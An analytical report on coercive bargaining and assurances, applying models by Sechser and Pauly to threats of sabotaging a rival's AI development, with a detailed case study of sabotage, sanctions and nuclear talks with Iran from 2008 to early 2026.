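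Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, and war would reduce a tough target's payoff by 0.1 and a weak target's by 0.3. A tough target expects 0.4 from fighting, so it will give up at most 0.6 to avoid war. A weak target expects only 0.2, so it will give up as much as 0.8.

The target may also face a second dispute, which counts for half as much as the first because it may never happen. If a weak target gives way the first time, it reveals its weakness and will face a demand for 0.8 in the second dispute. If it fights, the coercing state takes it for a tough target and asks for only 0.6. Under Sechser's formula, the weak target now refuses any first demand above 0.7. It will fight over a demand of 0.75, which it would have accepted if it were sure no other would follow.

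A stronger coercing state makes this worse in the model. War would harm it less, so it is more willing to start with a risky demand to find out what sort of target it faces.

In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded territory and bases from Finland to protect Leningrad. Finland refused and fought a much larger army. It eventually gave up more land than Stalin had first asked for, while the Soviet Union lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) uses this crisis to argue that strong states underestimate how much yielding would damage a weaker state's reputation. They could make up for that harm by demanding less or by offering a payment.

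In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that they succeeded more often when the coercing state had limited ability to make further challenges. The theory predicts this, but such data can't directly show what the targets feared.

In a dispute over AI, a state that has made its rival abandon one training run could object to the next one, and then to the purchase of new chips. Cebul and colleagues expect assurances to matter most when future disputes would resemble the present one, because a concession now shows how the target would behave in those disputes.

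### The target's decision

Sechser thinks a payment can make up for what a target loses by yielding, whereas Pauly objects that bribes don't address the target's suspicion. Both can be right, depending on how the target weighs the promise against the payment. In the simplest version of that calculation, the target complies if

(qd − qc)·P + k·B > C

Here qd is the chance of punishment if the target defies the demand, qc is the chance if it complies, and P is the harm the punishment would do to it. B is the value of the benefit on offer, k is how likely the target thinks it is to receive that benefit, and C is what it would lose by complying. For an AI project, C would include months lost in the race and secrets that inspectors might learn.

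The rule follows from comparing two expected losses. The target expects to lose qd·P if it defies the threat, and qc·P + C, less the k·B it expects to receive, if it complies. The threat affects this choice only through the difference between qd and qc, so a punishment that is certain either way has no effect, however severe it is.

Suppose P is 100, C is 30, qd is 0.8 and qc is 0.6. The threat is then worth 20, which is 10 less than the target would lose by complying. An offer worth 20 closes that gap only if the target thinks its chance of receiving the benefit is more than 50 percent. If a more believable promise lowered qc to 0.3, the threat would be worth 50, and the target would comply without any offer.

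The coercing state could instead threaten something worse. If P rose to 200 and the two chances stayed at 0.8 and 0.6, the threat would be worth 40 and the target would comply. Pauly likewise expects targets to accept a greater risk of betrayal when the punishment is more severe. But the coercing state might have to attack to prove that it could do such damage, and the attacks might raise qd to 0.9 and qc to 0.8. The threat would then be worth 20 again, and the target would have suffered more without being more willing to comply.

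A target that expects its rival to keep attacking will probably doubt the promised benefit too. In the original example, if k is only 0.4, the offer adds 8 to the threat's 20, and the target refuses. Safety help may also be worth little to a target that fears the help contains hidden flaws, as Pakistan feared that American nuclear locks contained a secret switch.

The benefit B counts only if it depends on compliance. Published safety research therefore adds nothing to the offer, because the target can use it whether or not it complies. Even a fully credible promise to stop the attacks would not answer the RAND objection to MAIM, because C may be as large as P when the demand is to give up AI development completely.

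### What covert sabotage adds

Covert sabotage makes a promise to stop harder to make and to believe. A government that denies sabotaging a project can't openly promise to stop, because that would be a confession. It can promise privately, but if it later breaks the promise, the target will struggle to prove that it was ever made. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage needs the coercing state to communicate clear red lines to its rival, which it can't do through an attack that passes for an equipment failure.

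Secret sabotage may also take little effort to continue once an intruder has access to the target's network, which gives the target less reason to expect restraint. Scholars who expected coercing states to stop after compliance were assuming that punishment is burdensome to carry out.

Pauly's concluding chapter describes a similar problem in computer crime. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea used the WannaCry virus to encrypt files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to restore them. After a week, only about 300 victims had paid. The hackers had given victims little reason to think payment would work, and they made little effort to restore the files. Some victims presumably had backups, or nothing on their computers worth $300, so distrust can't explain every refusal.

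Ordinary faults also make it harder to tell whether sabotage has stopped. Suppose a target's training runs suffer a serious unexplained fault in one month out of five without sabotage, and in three out of five with it. The target has agreed to slow down on a trial basis, and the coercing state says privately that the attacks are over. The target thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this is true.

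If a fault occurs in the first month, the target should think it 75 percent likely that the sabotage is continuing. If it treats this as its chance of being punished after complying, the threat in the earlier example is worth only 5, and even a fully believed offer of 20 would no longer persuade it to keep complying. A month without a fault would lower its suspicion to 33 percent, so a coercing state that had stopped could expect to regain some trust in time. But there is a 74 percent chance of at least one innocent fault in the first six months, when the target is deciding how to rebuild.

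The coercing state's allies can also undermine its promise not to attack a target that complies. If the target thinks that the coercing state has a 10 percent chance of attacking anyway and that an ally has an independent 50 percent chance, it will put the total risk at 55 percent. Even if the coercing state cut its own chance to zero, the risk would still be 50 percent. Pauly treats Israel as a potential spoiler in American bargaining with Iran. When attacks are secret, the target may also blame the wrong government and conclude that a state broke a promise it kept.

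Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better monitoring and cybersecurity may eventually make covert sabotage infeasible. Deterrence would then depend on threats of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. An open attack would let the attacker publicly promise to stop, but the target would have to weigh that promise during a military crisis.

### The case for keeping up the pressure

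A state that stops attacking before its rival has conceded anything may look exhausted or afraid. Pauly accepts that reassuring gestures can suggest a lack of resolve. Schelling observed that compelling an opponent often means punishing him until he acts, because starting the punishment may be the only way to show commitment. The political scientist Slantchev argues more generally that threats of force have little effect without a show of force.

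On this view, continued pressure makes the offer more persuasive. The target can see that a rival still attacking it has other options, so the offer looks voluntary. If the attacks have just ended, the target may suspect that its rival is offering safety research because it has run out of ways to hurt the target, which gives the target a reason to wait for better terms.

Some targets have doubted that an attacker would persist. Sechser's paper on costly signals reviews a book by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, whose case studies suggest that Saddam and Qaddafi both expected the United States to "drop a few bombs and go home". Chamberlain argues that modern warfare costs the United States so little that an attack reveals little about its determination. Sechser thinks targets should find it easy to believe that a state will use force when doing so costs it little. In his view, these rulers correctly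 saw that the United States was unwilling to fight a long ground war. President Obama had publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya in 2011.

Pressure helps the coercing state when it raises the expected danger of defiance more than the expected danger of compliance. The invented cases below keep P at 100, C at 30 and the offer at 20.

| What the target has seen | qd | qc | Value of the threat | Belief in the offer needed for compliance |
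|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats that it doubts | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | Above 50% |
| One open attack with a clear demand | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50 | No offer needed |
| Repeated attacks, some of them after concessions | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | Even certainty is not enough |
| A pause that looks like exhaustion | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20 | Above 50% |

The argument for pressure is therefore strongest early on, when the target still doubts the threat. It also depends on the coercing state attacking openly, controlling everyone who might attack, and stopping when the target complies. The argument for restraint gets stronger as attacks accumulate. A target that already puts the risk of defying at 0.8 can raise that estimate by at most 0.2, while its estimate of the risk after complying could still rise much more.

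A pause works only if it reduces the target's fear of attack after complying by more than it reduces its fear of attack after defying. It fails if the target concludes that the danger has passed. Libya in 2003 fits this pattern because the invasion of Iraq kept the danger of defiance obvious while American and British officials spent months persuading Qaddafi that he could safely comply.

The argument about resolve does little to support covert attacks, because a target learns nothing about its rival's resolve from sabotage that it mistakes for faulty chips.

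## Did sabotage help or hinder the nuclear talks with Iran up to 2015?

Iran is the closest precedent for combining sabotage with negotiation over a strategic technology. Between 2008 and 2012, attackers damaged its nuclear equipment and killed several of its scientists. In July 2015, Iran agreed to strict limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The attacks didn't prevent an agreement, but it is harder to tell whether they helped produce one.

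The dispute was mainly about enrichment, which raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent. Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, tubes that spin very fast, at a large plant in Natanz and a smaller one inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. It negotiated with six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, regularly counted the centrifuges, so there are unusually good figures on the sabotage's effects.

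### The two tracks by date

Press reports attribute the Stuxnet worm to the United States and Israel. D'Ascanio's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2015), a teaching case on the law of war, reprints much of the best-known report, a New York Times article based on interviews with participants. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) relays a Washington Post report with the same conclusion. The US government had never admitted using a cyberweapon when these reports appeared.

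CBS News' *U.S. pushing Israel to stop assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists* attributes the killings to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, but Israel has never acknowledged them. Most of the dates below for negotiations and sanctions come from Pauly.

| Date | Sabotage, and who is reported to have done it | Talks and sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | First small cyberattacks on Natanz (United States and Israel) | UN sanctions in force; Iran continues to enrich |
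| 2009 | Cyberattacks continue under President Obama (United States and Israel) | Obama offers talks without preconditions; a fuel-swap proposal fails |
| January 2010 | Killing of Masoud Alimohammadi (Israel) | Washington prepares tighter sanctions |
| June to November 2010 | Stuxnet becomes public; killing of Majid Shahriari (Israel) | The UN and the US Congress tighten sanctions |
| July 2011 | Killing of Darioush Rezaeinejad (Israel) | Stalemate |
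| January to March 2012 | Killing of Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan and a colleague (Israel) | The EU cuts Iranian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system |
| Summer 2012 | Explosives cut the power lines to Fordow (culprit unknown) | American and Iranian officials meet secretly in Oman |
| 2013 | No further killing of a nuclear scientist reported | More talks in Oman; Hassan Rouhani wins Iran's presidency; interim deal in November |
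| 2014 to July 2015 | No further killing of a nuclear scientist reported | Two extensions, a framework in March 2015, and the final deal on July 14 |

### What Stuxnet destroyed

Stuxnet worked by changing the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz. The plant had no internet connection, so the worm had to arrive on something like a memory stick that someone had used in an infected computer. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes one of its attack sequences. The worm first sped up the motors for 15 minutes, toward a speed at which the aluminum rotors would probably fly apart. It waited about 27 days, slowed them for 50 minutes, and later began again. Meanwhile, it sent the control room recordings of normal operation. The developers had tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered.

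The attackers wanted Iran to blame bad parts or incompetence, and for a time it apparently did. David Sanger, who wrote the New York Times report, told an interviewer that Iran fired staff and took working centrifuges offline while it looked for the fault (WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012)).

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but not a certain one, because up to 10 percent of these centrifuges broke each year anyway and poor manufacturing could have caused a larger failure. Press reports have since strengthened the case for Stuxnet, though they date the damage differently. Sanger's sources said that nearly 1,000 centrifuges failed in the summer of 2010, shortly after the worm escaped onto the internet, but inspectors had already recorded the main loss by February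 2010. The inspectors' counts are better evidence for the date than officials' recollections two years later, although there may have been a second, smaller loss.

The damage had little effect on the longer trend, judging by figures for the main plant at Natanz in *IAEA Report on Iran* (Albright and Shire, 2009), *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2009), and *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann, 2013).

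| Date | Centrifuges enriching | Centrifuges installed | Low-enriched uranium produced to date (as hexafluoride gas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 4,920 | 7,052 | 1,339 kg |
| November 2009 | 3,936 | 8,692 | 1,763 kg |
| November 2013 | About 8,700 | 16,428 | About 10,357 kg |

Iran produced about 85 kilograms a month between the first two dates and an average of about 180 a month over the next four years. Production rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking. The plant did suffer, since its output stayed far below what the machines were designed for. In one section, the number of centrifuge groups enriching fell from 12 in June 2009 to six by November, and it had not fully recovered by August 2010.

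Estimates of how much Stuxnet delayed Iran vary widely. According to Sanger, the American government estimated internally that the worm set back Iran's progress toward a weapon by 18 months to two years, but some outside experts thought Iran had recovered fairly quickly. Albright's institute, quoted by the Iran Times, later found that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the buildup of enriched uranium. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, saw at best a "temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment. Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence of damage is inconclusive and that the worm may even have helped Iran overall.

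These estimates conflict less than they seem to. The skeptics compare Iran's output with its earlier output, whereas the American estimate is relative to where Iran would have been without the worm. Sanger points out that nobody can know whether Iran would otherwise have built much better centrifuges. But the estimate of 18 months to two years came from the government that ran the operation, and no public data confirm it. The inspectors' figures support at most a delay of some months in expanding the plant.

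### The killings and the explosion near Fordow

According to CBS News, the Mossad wanted the killings to slow the program and to deter educated Iranians from joining it. But Fereydoun Abbasi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told the IAEA's general conference that hundreds of specialists volunteered after the death of Ahmadi Roshan, whom he called a key figure in enrichment (Abbasi 2012, *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi*). Abbasi had an obvious reason to say so, and there is no independent measure of how the killings affected recruitment or the pace of work.

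In the same speech, Abbasi disclosed that explosives had cut the power lines from Qom to Fordow on August 17, 2012. He said explosives had also cut the lines at Natanz, but he gave no date. A sudden loss of power can break centrifuges, but Abbasi said the attack did no damage, according to Ynetnews. He didn't say who was responsible, according to DW's *Iran suggests sabotage at IAEA* (2012).

By mid-November, Iran had installed 644 more centrifuges at Fordow, filling the plant, and nearly 1,000 more at Natanz (Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities*). Abbasi told the conference that Iran's recent expansion was partly meant "to deal with possible damages". Most of the new centrifuges at Fordow were idle, and only 696 there were enriching, the same number as before. This fits his explanation that Iran wanted spare capacity in case of attack, but Iran could also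 give up idle centrifuges later in a negotiation.

In 2009 Iran told the IAEA that Natanz was a potential target for military attack and that it needed Fordow as a second plant so that enrichment could continue. This was probably not its only reason for building Fordow. Satellite images showed construction at the site as early as 2002, and Iranian documents that Israel stole in 2018 describe Fordow as part of an earlier plan to make material for weapons. The threats may still have made a protected site more attractive.

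### Were inspectors helping the saboteurs?

Abbasi suggested that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the IAEA. He said that on the morning after the Fordow explosion an inspector asked to make an unannounced visit, and he wondered who else could have recorded the damage so quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian official suggests ‘saboteurs’ in U.N. nuclear agency* (2012) noted that he made the accusation just before Iran was due to meet the world powers.

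The timing of the visit is weak evidence. The IAEA made 31 unannounced inspections at Natanz between March 2007 and November 2009, about one a month, so a surprise request was routine. IAEA officials firmly denied that inspectors had taken part in sabotage, according to a press report reposted on the blog Global Chessboard (2012).

Abbasi's complaint about the IAEA's published reports was stronger. The reports gave the number of centrifuges and the amount of uranium passing through them, which he said saboteurs could use to see how well an attack had worked. Albright and colleagues had used the reports to estimate the damage from Stuxnet, and the attackers could have done the same. Abbasi said that in May 2012 he had shown the agency's director general a piece of equipment with explosives hidden inside and asked him to stop publishing such details. He complained that the next report was even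 more precise.

Iran and the IAEA had been deadlocked since 2011 over evidence of past weapons work. They agreed on a plan to resolve their disputes in November 2013, the same month Iran reached an interim deal with the six powers (SIPRI's *Nuclear Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*). The final deal gave inspectors much more access, including to uranium mills and the supply of nuclear equipment. Iran's suspicion of the inspectors may have prolonged the deadlock, but Iran still accepted them once it had a deal it wanted.

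### Did the attacks stop when serious talks began?

Most of the known attacks came before the serious bargaining. The last killing of a nuclear scientist before the 2015 deal was in January 2012, and the first secret meeting in Oman took place that summer. The New York Times had by then reported that Obama personally ordered cyberattacks on Natanz, but Iranian officials still met his envoys. The explosion near Fordow seems to have come after that first meeting, but American officials returned to Oman for more secret talks in March 2013.

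CBS News reported in early 2014, citing people close to Israeli intelligence, that the Obama administration had pressed Israel to stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists. The sources described the pressure as "more than a hint" and said the Mossad had come to consider the killings too dangerous for its own agents. After the interim deal, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered the Mossad to concentrate on finding evidence that Iran was cheating.

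The report gives no start date for the American pressure, so it doesn't establish that Washington halted the killings in order to negotiate. Undisclosed sabotage may also have continued after 2012. But the public record is consistent with a large reduction in violence before Iran made its main concessions. The case is therefore evidence that a state may bargain with governments that recently attacked it, but much weaker evidence that it will bargain while attacks continue.

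Iran's negotiators seem to have worried about another attack. Jake Sullivan, an American official at the first Oman meeting, told Pauly that the Iranians wanted a promise that the United States would not attack them and, he believed, some language covering Israel. Abbasi alleged that assassins had also targeted Iranians who negotiated with the IAEA. In public, however, Iranian officials complained at least as much about sanctions. They said that Iran had received only harsher treatment when it cooperated and that Washington really wanted to overthrow its government.

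### How Washington made its promises more believable

Pauly argues that Iran agreed to the 2015 deal because it faced severe pressure and came to believe that it could escape some of that pressure by complying. He finds that American officials eased the assurance dilemma by addressing several of Iran's doubts.

Iran doubted that sanctions would really end. The United States had imposed them over several decades for reasons including terrorism, missiles and human rights. It could have lifted a nuclear sanction and then reimposed it for another reason. The negotiators therefore limited the bargain to the nuclear issue and listed the organizations that would get relief. The final text made it a violation to reimpose the same sanctions on other grounds. As a compromise on Iran's central bank, Washington still labeled it a money-laundering concern, but the bank regained access to its frozen foreign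 assets and to SWIFT.

Congress also raised doubts about whether a deal would last. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could cancel the deal with "the stroke of a pen". The White House negotiated a law that let Congress review the agreement. Obama could veto a vote of disapproval, so blocking the agreement would take two-thirds of both chambers. The law passed in May, two months before the final deal. It protected the agreement from that Congress, but the next president was still free to withdraw and did so in 2018.

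Israel might also have attacked on its own. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) describes how Israel repeatedly signaled in 2011 and 2012 that it might soon strike Iran's nuclear sites, while the United States increased its own pressure on Iran and tried to hold Israel back. According to Pauly, Washington refused to supply the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs that Israel needed, but showed Israeli officials that American forces could strike the sites themselves. It also sent senior visitors so often that an Israeli attack would have endangered or embarrassed one of them. Talk of an imminent strike had faded by the fall of 2012.

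Pauly adds that Iran feared what it might reveal by complying. American officials already knew much about its past weapons work, so they didn't insist on a full confession. Israel later stole part of Iran's nuclear archive. Pauly compared those documents with the IAEA's reports from before the deal and found that they mostly added detail. This suggests that spying helped the negotiations, even if sabotage did not, because it let the United States accept a deal without first making Iran admit everything.

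The account of Israel is the least certain part. Pauly relies heavily on interviews with American officials to explain how Iran interpreted the restraint of Israel. Israel's own generals and intelligence chiefs opposed a strike, and their opposition may have done more to prevent one than anything Washington did. Sanctions also became much harsher in the same months, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which change brought Iran to the talks in Oman. If Israel was behind the explosion near Fordow, American influence over its air force did not extend to all its covert operations.

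Iran did not always need assurances to make concessions. In 2003, after American troops invaded Iraq, Iran suspended enrichment and stopped its organized effort to build a bomb, although Washington had promised it nothing. Pauly accepts that fear explains this better than his theory does. But Iran continued some of its weapons research in secret, so the concession was partial.

### Did sabotage buy time?

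The best argument that sabotage helped is that it gave sanctions time to work. Obama continued the cyberattacks in 2010 because he considered them the best hope of disrupting the program until sanctions reduced Iran's oil income. The harshest sanctions took effect in 2012. If Iran had been 18 months further ahead by then, Israel might have decided it couldn't wait for diplomacy.

This argument depends heavily on the American estimate of the delay. Also, Israel's most urgent fear was about Fordow, where Iran was moving enrichment out of reach of Israeli bombs. Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, said in late 2011 that the program would be largely immune to an Israeli attack within about a year. Stuxnet had damaged Natanz but did nothing to slow the work at Fordow. Sabotage may have gained some time, but there is no good evidence that the talks would have failed without it.

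### Did sanctions and the enrichment concession do the work?

The economic pressure on Iran was much larger and easier to see than the pressure from sabotage. Iran's economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014, its currency lost more than half its value, and its crude oil exports halved from 2011 to 2013. Rouhani campaigned on the damage, saying it was good for centrifuges to spin as long as people's lives were "also spinning". The secret channel had opened a year before his election, so the change of president can't fully explain the talks.

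In August 2013, American negotiators offered to consider letting Iran keep a small, closely monitored enrichment program. Iran signed the interim deal three months later. Pauly doesn't think this concession was decisive, because the six powers had already hinted at it in 2006 and Iran had refused. Richard Nephew, who worked on sanctions at the State Department, told him that Iran had "pocketed" the idea long before. But the 2006 proposal required Iran to suspend enrichment before negotiating, a condition Washington dropped before the 2013 offer. The concession probably mattered more than Pauly allows, though it can't explain why Iran opened the secret channel a year earlier.

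Sanctions alone were not enough either. After the United States left the deal and restored them, Iran's oil exports fell in 2020 to less than half their 2013 level. Iran had negotiated in 2013, but this time it expanded enrichment. Pauly attributes the difference to the lack of assurance, since American officials had added many demands and some openly wanted the government to fall.

The negotiations also limited Iran's nuclear program far more than Stuxnet had. Iran installed over 1,800 of its standard centrifuges at Natanz between May and August 2013, but only four in the next three months, as the talks advanced. Davenport and colleagues interpreted this as a political decision to pause. The final deal required Iran to ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, or roughly 13,000 at the 2013 count, compared with the 1,000 or so whose loss is attributed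 to Stuxnet.

### Did sabotage harden Iran and delay a deal?

Iran's behavior somewhat supports this explanation. It added centrifuges after the attacks, accused inspectors of helping its enemies, and treated the dead scientists as martyrs. Abbasi presented the program's growth as proof that Iran could resist pressure.

But Stuxnet can't easily explain the failure of the 2009 fuel swap, the most promising offer before 2012. Under the proposal, Iran would have sent much of its low-enriched uranium to Russia and received fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was interested until domestic critics accused him of weakness. Iran didn't yet understand why its centrifuges were failing and blamed bad workmanship, so it couldn't have rejected the swap out of resentment at the attack. Iran had also been adding centrifuges before it discovered the worm, so some of the later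 growth would probably have happened anyway.

The killings are a more plausible obstacle, because Iran recognized them as attacks at once. They may have made negotiating politically harder in 2010 and 2011, but Iran may also have held out because sanctions were not yet at their most painful. Qaddafi's fall didn't keep Iran from making a deal either, and Pauly said in an interview that reputation may matter less than policymakers in Washington think (Edel-Hänni 2018, *Reid Pauly*).

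Of the three explanations, the combination of sanctions, acceptance of Iranian enrichment, and a believable promise of sanctions relief best fits the timing and size of Iran's concessions. Sabotage may have helped slightly by slowing work at Natanz or hurt slightly by deepening distrust, but the public record is too limited to show which effect was larger.

### Safety help in the final deal

Iran's main rewards were relief from sanctions and acceptance of limited enrichment; safety help was a minor addition. Pauly classifies the sanctions relief as an assurance, because it ended a punishment, but it was also the largest practical benefit for Iran.

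The 2015 deal's offer of safety cooperation is in *Annex III*, which covers civil nuclear cooperation and is published by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The six powers said they were "prepared to cooperate" with Iran on a Nuclear Safety Centre. They would also train reactor operators and regulators, arrange visits to foreign nuclear plants, and help Iran prepare for severe accidents. A separate project to rebuild the unfinished Arak reactor included a review against international safety standards. The main text of the deal, known as the *JCPOA*, provides for such civil cooperation only "as appropriate", and the clauses on safety training set no budget or deadline.

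The annex also offered training to help Iran protect its nuclear sites against sabotage. Iran had accepted, at least on paper, security training from a group that included one of the governments reported to have sabotaged it. The Jewish Press reported that the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom made the clause its lead story and predicted that even the deal's biggest supporters would struggle to explain it. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, saw the annex as a starting point for improving Iran's nuclear security, including against terrorists.

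The offer of safety help to Iran is a closer precedent for helping a sabotaged rival than the American help to Russia or Pakistan, but it is still limited. Most of the safety training concerned reactors and their regulators, whereas the attackers had mainly targeted enrichment. Iran also received the offer together with much larger benefits, so its acceptance shows little about how much it valued safety help. The last point the negotiators settled was the wording of the UN resolution that would lift the sanctions.

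## What happened when Iran was attacked during talks from 2021 to 2026?

Between 2021 and 2026, attackers struck Iran three times while it was negotiating with the United States over its nuclear program. An explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in June 2025, and the same two countries began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026. Most of the known attacks before the 2015 deal ended before serious bargaining began, so the later attacks are a better test of whether a state will make a deal with governments that are attacking it.

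### The withdrawal of 2018

Iran had reason to distrust American promises before any of these attacks. On May 8, 2018, President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal and began to restore the sanctions that the deal had lifted. He called the idea that Iran wanted only peaceful nuclear energy "a giant fiction", and his administration objected that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. But IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits, and Iran kept to them for about another year before exceeding them.

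The 2018 withdrawal involved no force. Iran learned from it that sanctions could return even if it complied, whereas a state attacked during talks learns that negotiating won't protect it. Either lesson could explain why Iran distrusted a later offer, but they should lead to different demands. A government worried about another withdrawal will want sanctions relief that a future president can't cancel, while one worried mainly about being bombed will want guarantees against force.

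In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist. The killing prompted Iran to enact a new law within days. According to the Atlantic Council's *FAST THINKING*, the law required Iran to increase enrichment at once and to expel inspectors if the United States didn't lift sanctions by early February.

### April 2021: the blackout at Natanz

In early April 2021, Iran and the Biden administration began indirect talks in Vienna on reviving the 2015 deal. Under a revived deal, the United States would lift the sanctions it had restored, and Iran would return to the limits on its nuclear program. They disagreed about who should move first. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Abbas Araghchi, Iran's chief negotiator, wanted the United States to lift all the sanctions, and Iran to verify this, before Iran did anything in return.

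The attack came on April 11, about a week into the talks. An explosion in a tunnel carrying both the main and backup power cables cut off electricity to thousands of centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, and anonymous officials told Israeli newspapers that Israel was responsible, according to the Arms Control Association. The White House said the United States was "not involved in any manner".

On April 12, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif vowed revenge but said the attack would not stop the talks (Al Jazeera's *Iran’s Zarif blames Israel for Natanz incident, vows revenge*). The next day he warned that it did affect them (Associated Press' *Sabotage hurts nuclear deal talks in Vienna, Iran FM Zarif warns*, 2021). The United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2021) published his letter to the UN secretary-general, in which he told Washington to stop using either sanctions or the sabotage as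 "negotiating leverage". He also alleged that Israeli officials had openly threatened such operations to prevent a return to the deal.

Iran stayed in the talks but expanded its program. On April 13, Araghchi announced that Iran would enrich uranium to 60 percent, far above any level it had previously acknowledged, and add 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran said it needed the more highly enriched uranium to make medical isotopes, but President Hassan Rouhani called the decision a direct response to the attack, which fits the timing better. Zarif thought the sabotage would strengthen Iran's bargaining position. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence officer who had monitored the program, told RFE/RL that Iran's move was unlikely to force Washington to accept its demands.

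Negotiators were back in Vienna by April 19, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iran nuclear talks are moving ahead, despite Israeli attack* (2021). The talks continued, with long breaks, into 2022 and produced a near-final draft but no agreement. The blackout is a poor explanation for that failure. Iran elected a more hard-line president in June 2021, and his government took five months to return to Vienna. The United States had abandoned the deal in 2018, so Iran then asked for a guarantee that no future US president would do so again. President Biden had no legal power to give one.

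Iran had already restricted inspections before the blackout. On February 23, 2021, under the law passed after Fakhrizadeh's death, it ended the IAEA's right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. Under a temporary arrangement, the agency's cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings. Iran extended this arrangement for a month in May, after the blackout, and let it lapse in June.

Another attack that June, on a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts, affected inspections more directly. Iran removed the agency's cameras there and refused to allow new ones until December, saying it was investigating whether the saboteurs had used the old ones. Takeyh had written in April, in *The Natanz Blackout*, that the one clear lesson of the explosion was how easily outsiders could infiltrate Iran's nuclear sites. A government whose sites have been infiltrated will tend to suspect anyone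 with access to them, including inspectors.

### June 2025: Israeli and American strikes

When Trump returned to office in 2025, he restored his "maximum pressure" sanctions. On March 7 he announced that he had written to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to propose talks. According to the Emirati political scientist Abdulkhaleq Abdullah, Trump demanded in the letter that Iran dismantle its nuclear program, end all enrichment and stop supporting armed groups in the region. In return, Trump offered to lift sanctions and normalize relations. He set a deadline of about two months and threatened military strikes if Iran refused to negotiate.

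Five rounds of indirect talks began on April 12. An Iranian news outlet described a proposal in which Iran would first temporarily lower its enrichment to 3.67 percent in exchange for access to frozen funds and permission to export oil. Iran would later give up high-level enrichment permanently and restore full inspections in exchange for further sanctions relief. Iran also suggested that American companies could help build at least 19 nuclear reactors. On May 27, Trump said the two sides were close to a deal with strong inspections. But the main dispute remained, because Washington wanted Iran to end all enrichment and Iran wanted to keep some.

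Israel attacked on June 13, two days before the sixth round of talks was due to begin in Oman. It struck nuclear sites and killed military leaders and nuclear scientists. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Israel had acted alone, but Trump said he had given Iran 60 days to make a deal and that this was day 61. Iran withdrew from the talks.

On June 19, the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack, because there was still a chance of negotiations. Diplomacy continued the next day in Geneva, where Iranian, British, French and German ministers met. On June 22, American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Araghchi, by then foreign minister, complained that Israel had wrecked Iran's talks with the United States and that the United States had then wrecked Iran's talks with Europe.

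The fighting stopped on June 24. Iran and the United States didn't resume negotiations until February 2026, more than seven months later.

The attack damaged inspections far more than the one in 2021 had. Iran had told the IAEA in June about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it the day Israel attacked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Inspectors had still not seen it in November 2026.

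On July 2, 2025, a law took effect that suspended Iran's cooperation with the agency until Iran was satisfied that its nuclear sites and scientists were safe. Iranian officials also accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack, because its board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the attack. In September, Araghchi and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. But European governments had already started the process to restore UN sanctions, which returned at the end of that month. Iran formally ended the Cairo arrangement in November, after the agency's board passed another critical resolution. The attack closed the bombed sites to inspectors, and the sanctions and the dispute at the agency helped keep them closed.

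### February 2026: war two days after Geneva

Talks resumed on February 6, 2026, while the United States was assembling its largest force in the region since the Iraq War. After a meeting in Geneva on February 17, an American official said Iran would return within two weeks with detailed proposals (Bloomberg Government, *US, Iran Hail Progress in Nuclear Talks After Trump Threats*, 2026). The negotiators met there again on February 26. The mediator, Omani foreign minister Badr al-Busaidi, reported progress and said technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week (The Algemeiner, *US, Iran Make Progress in Talks, Will Meet Again Soon, Mediator Says*, 2026). But Iranian state television reported that Iran was determined to keep enriching uranium (WYSU, 2026).

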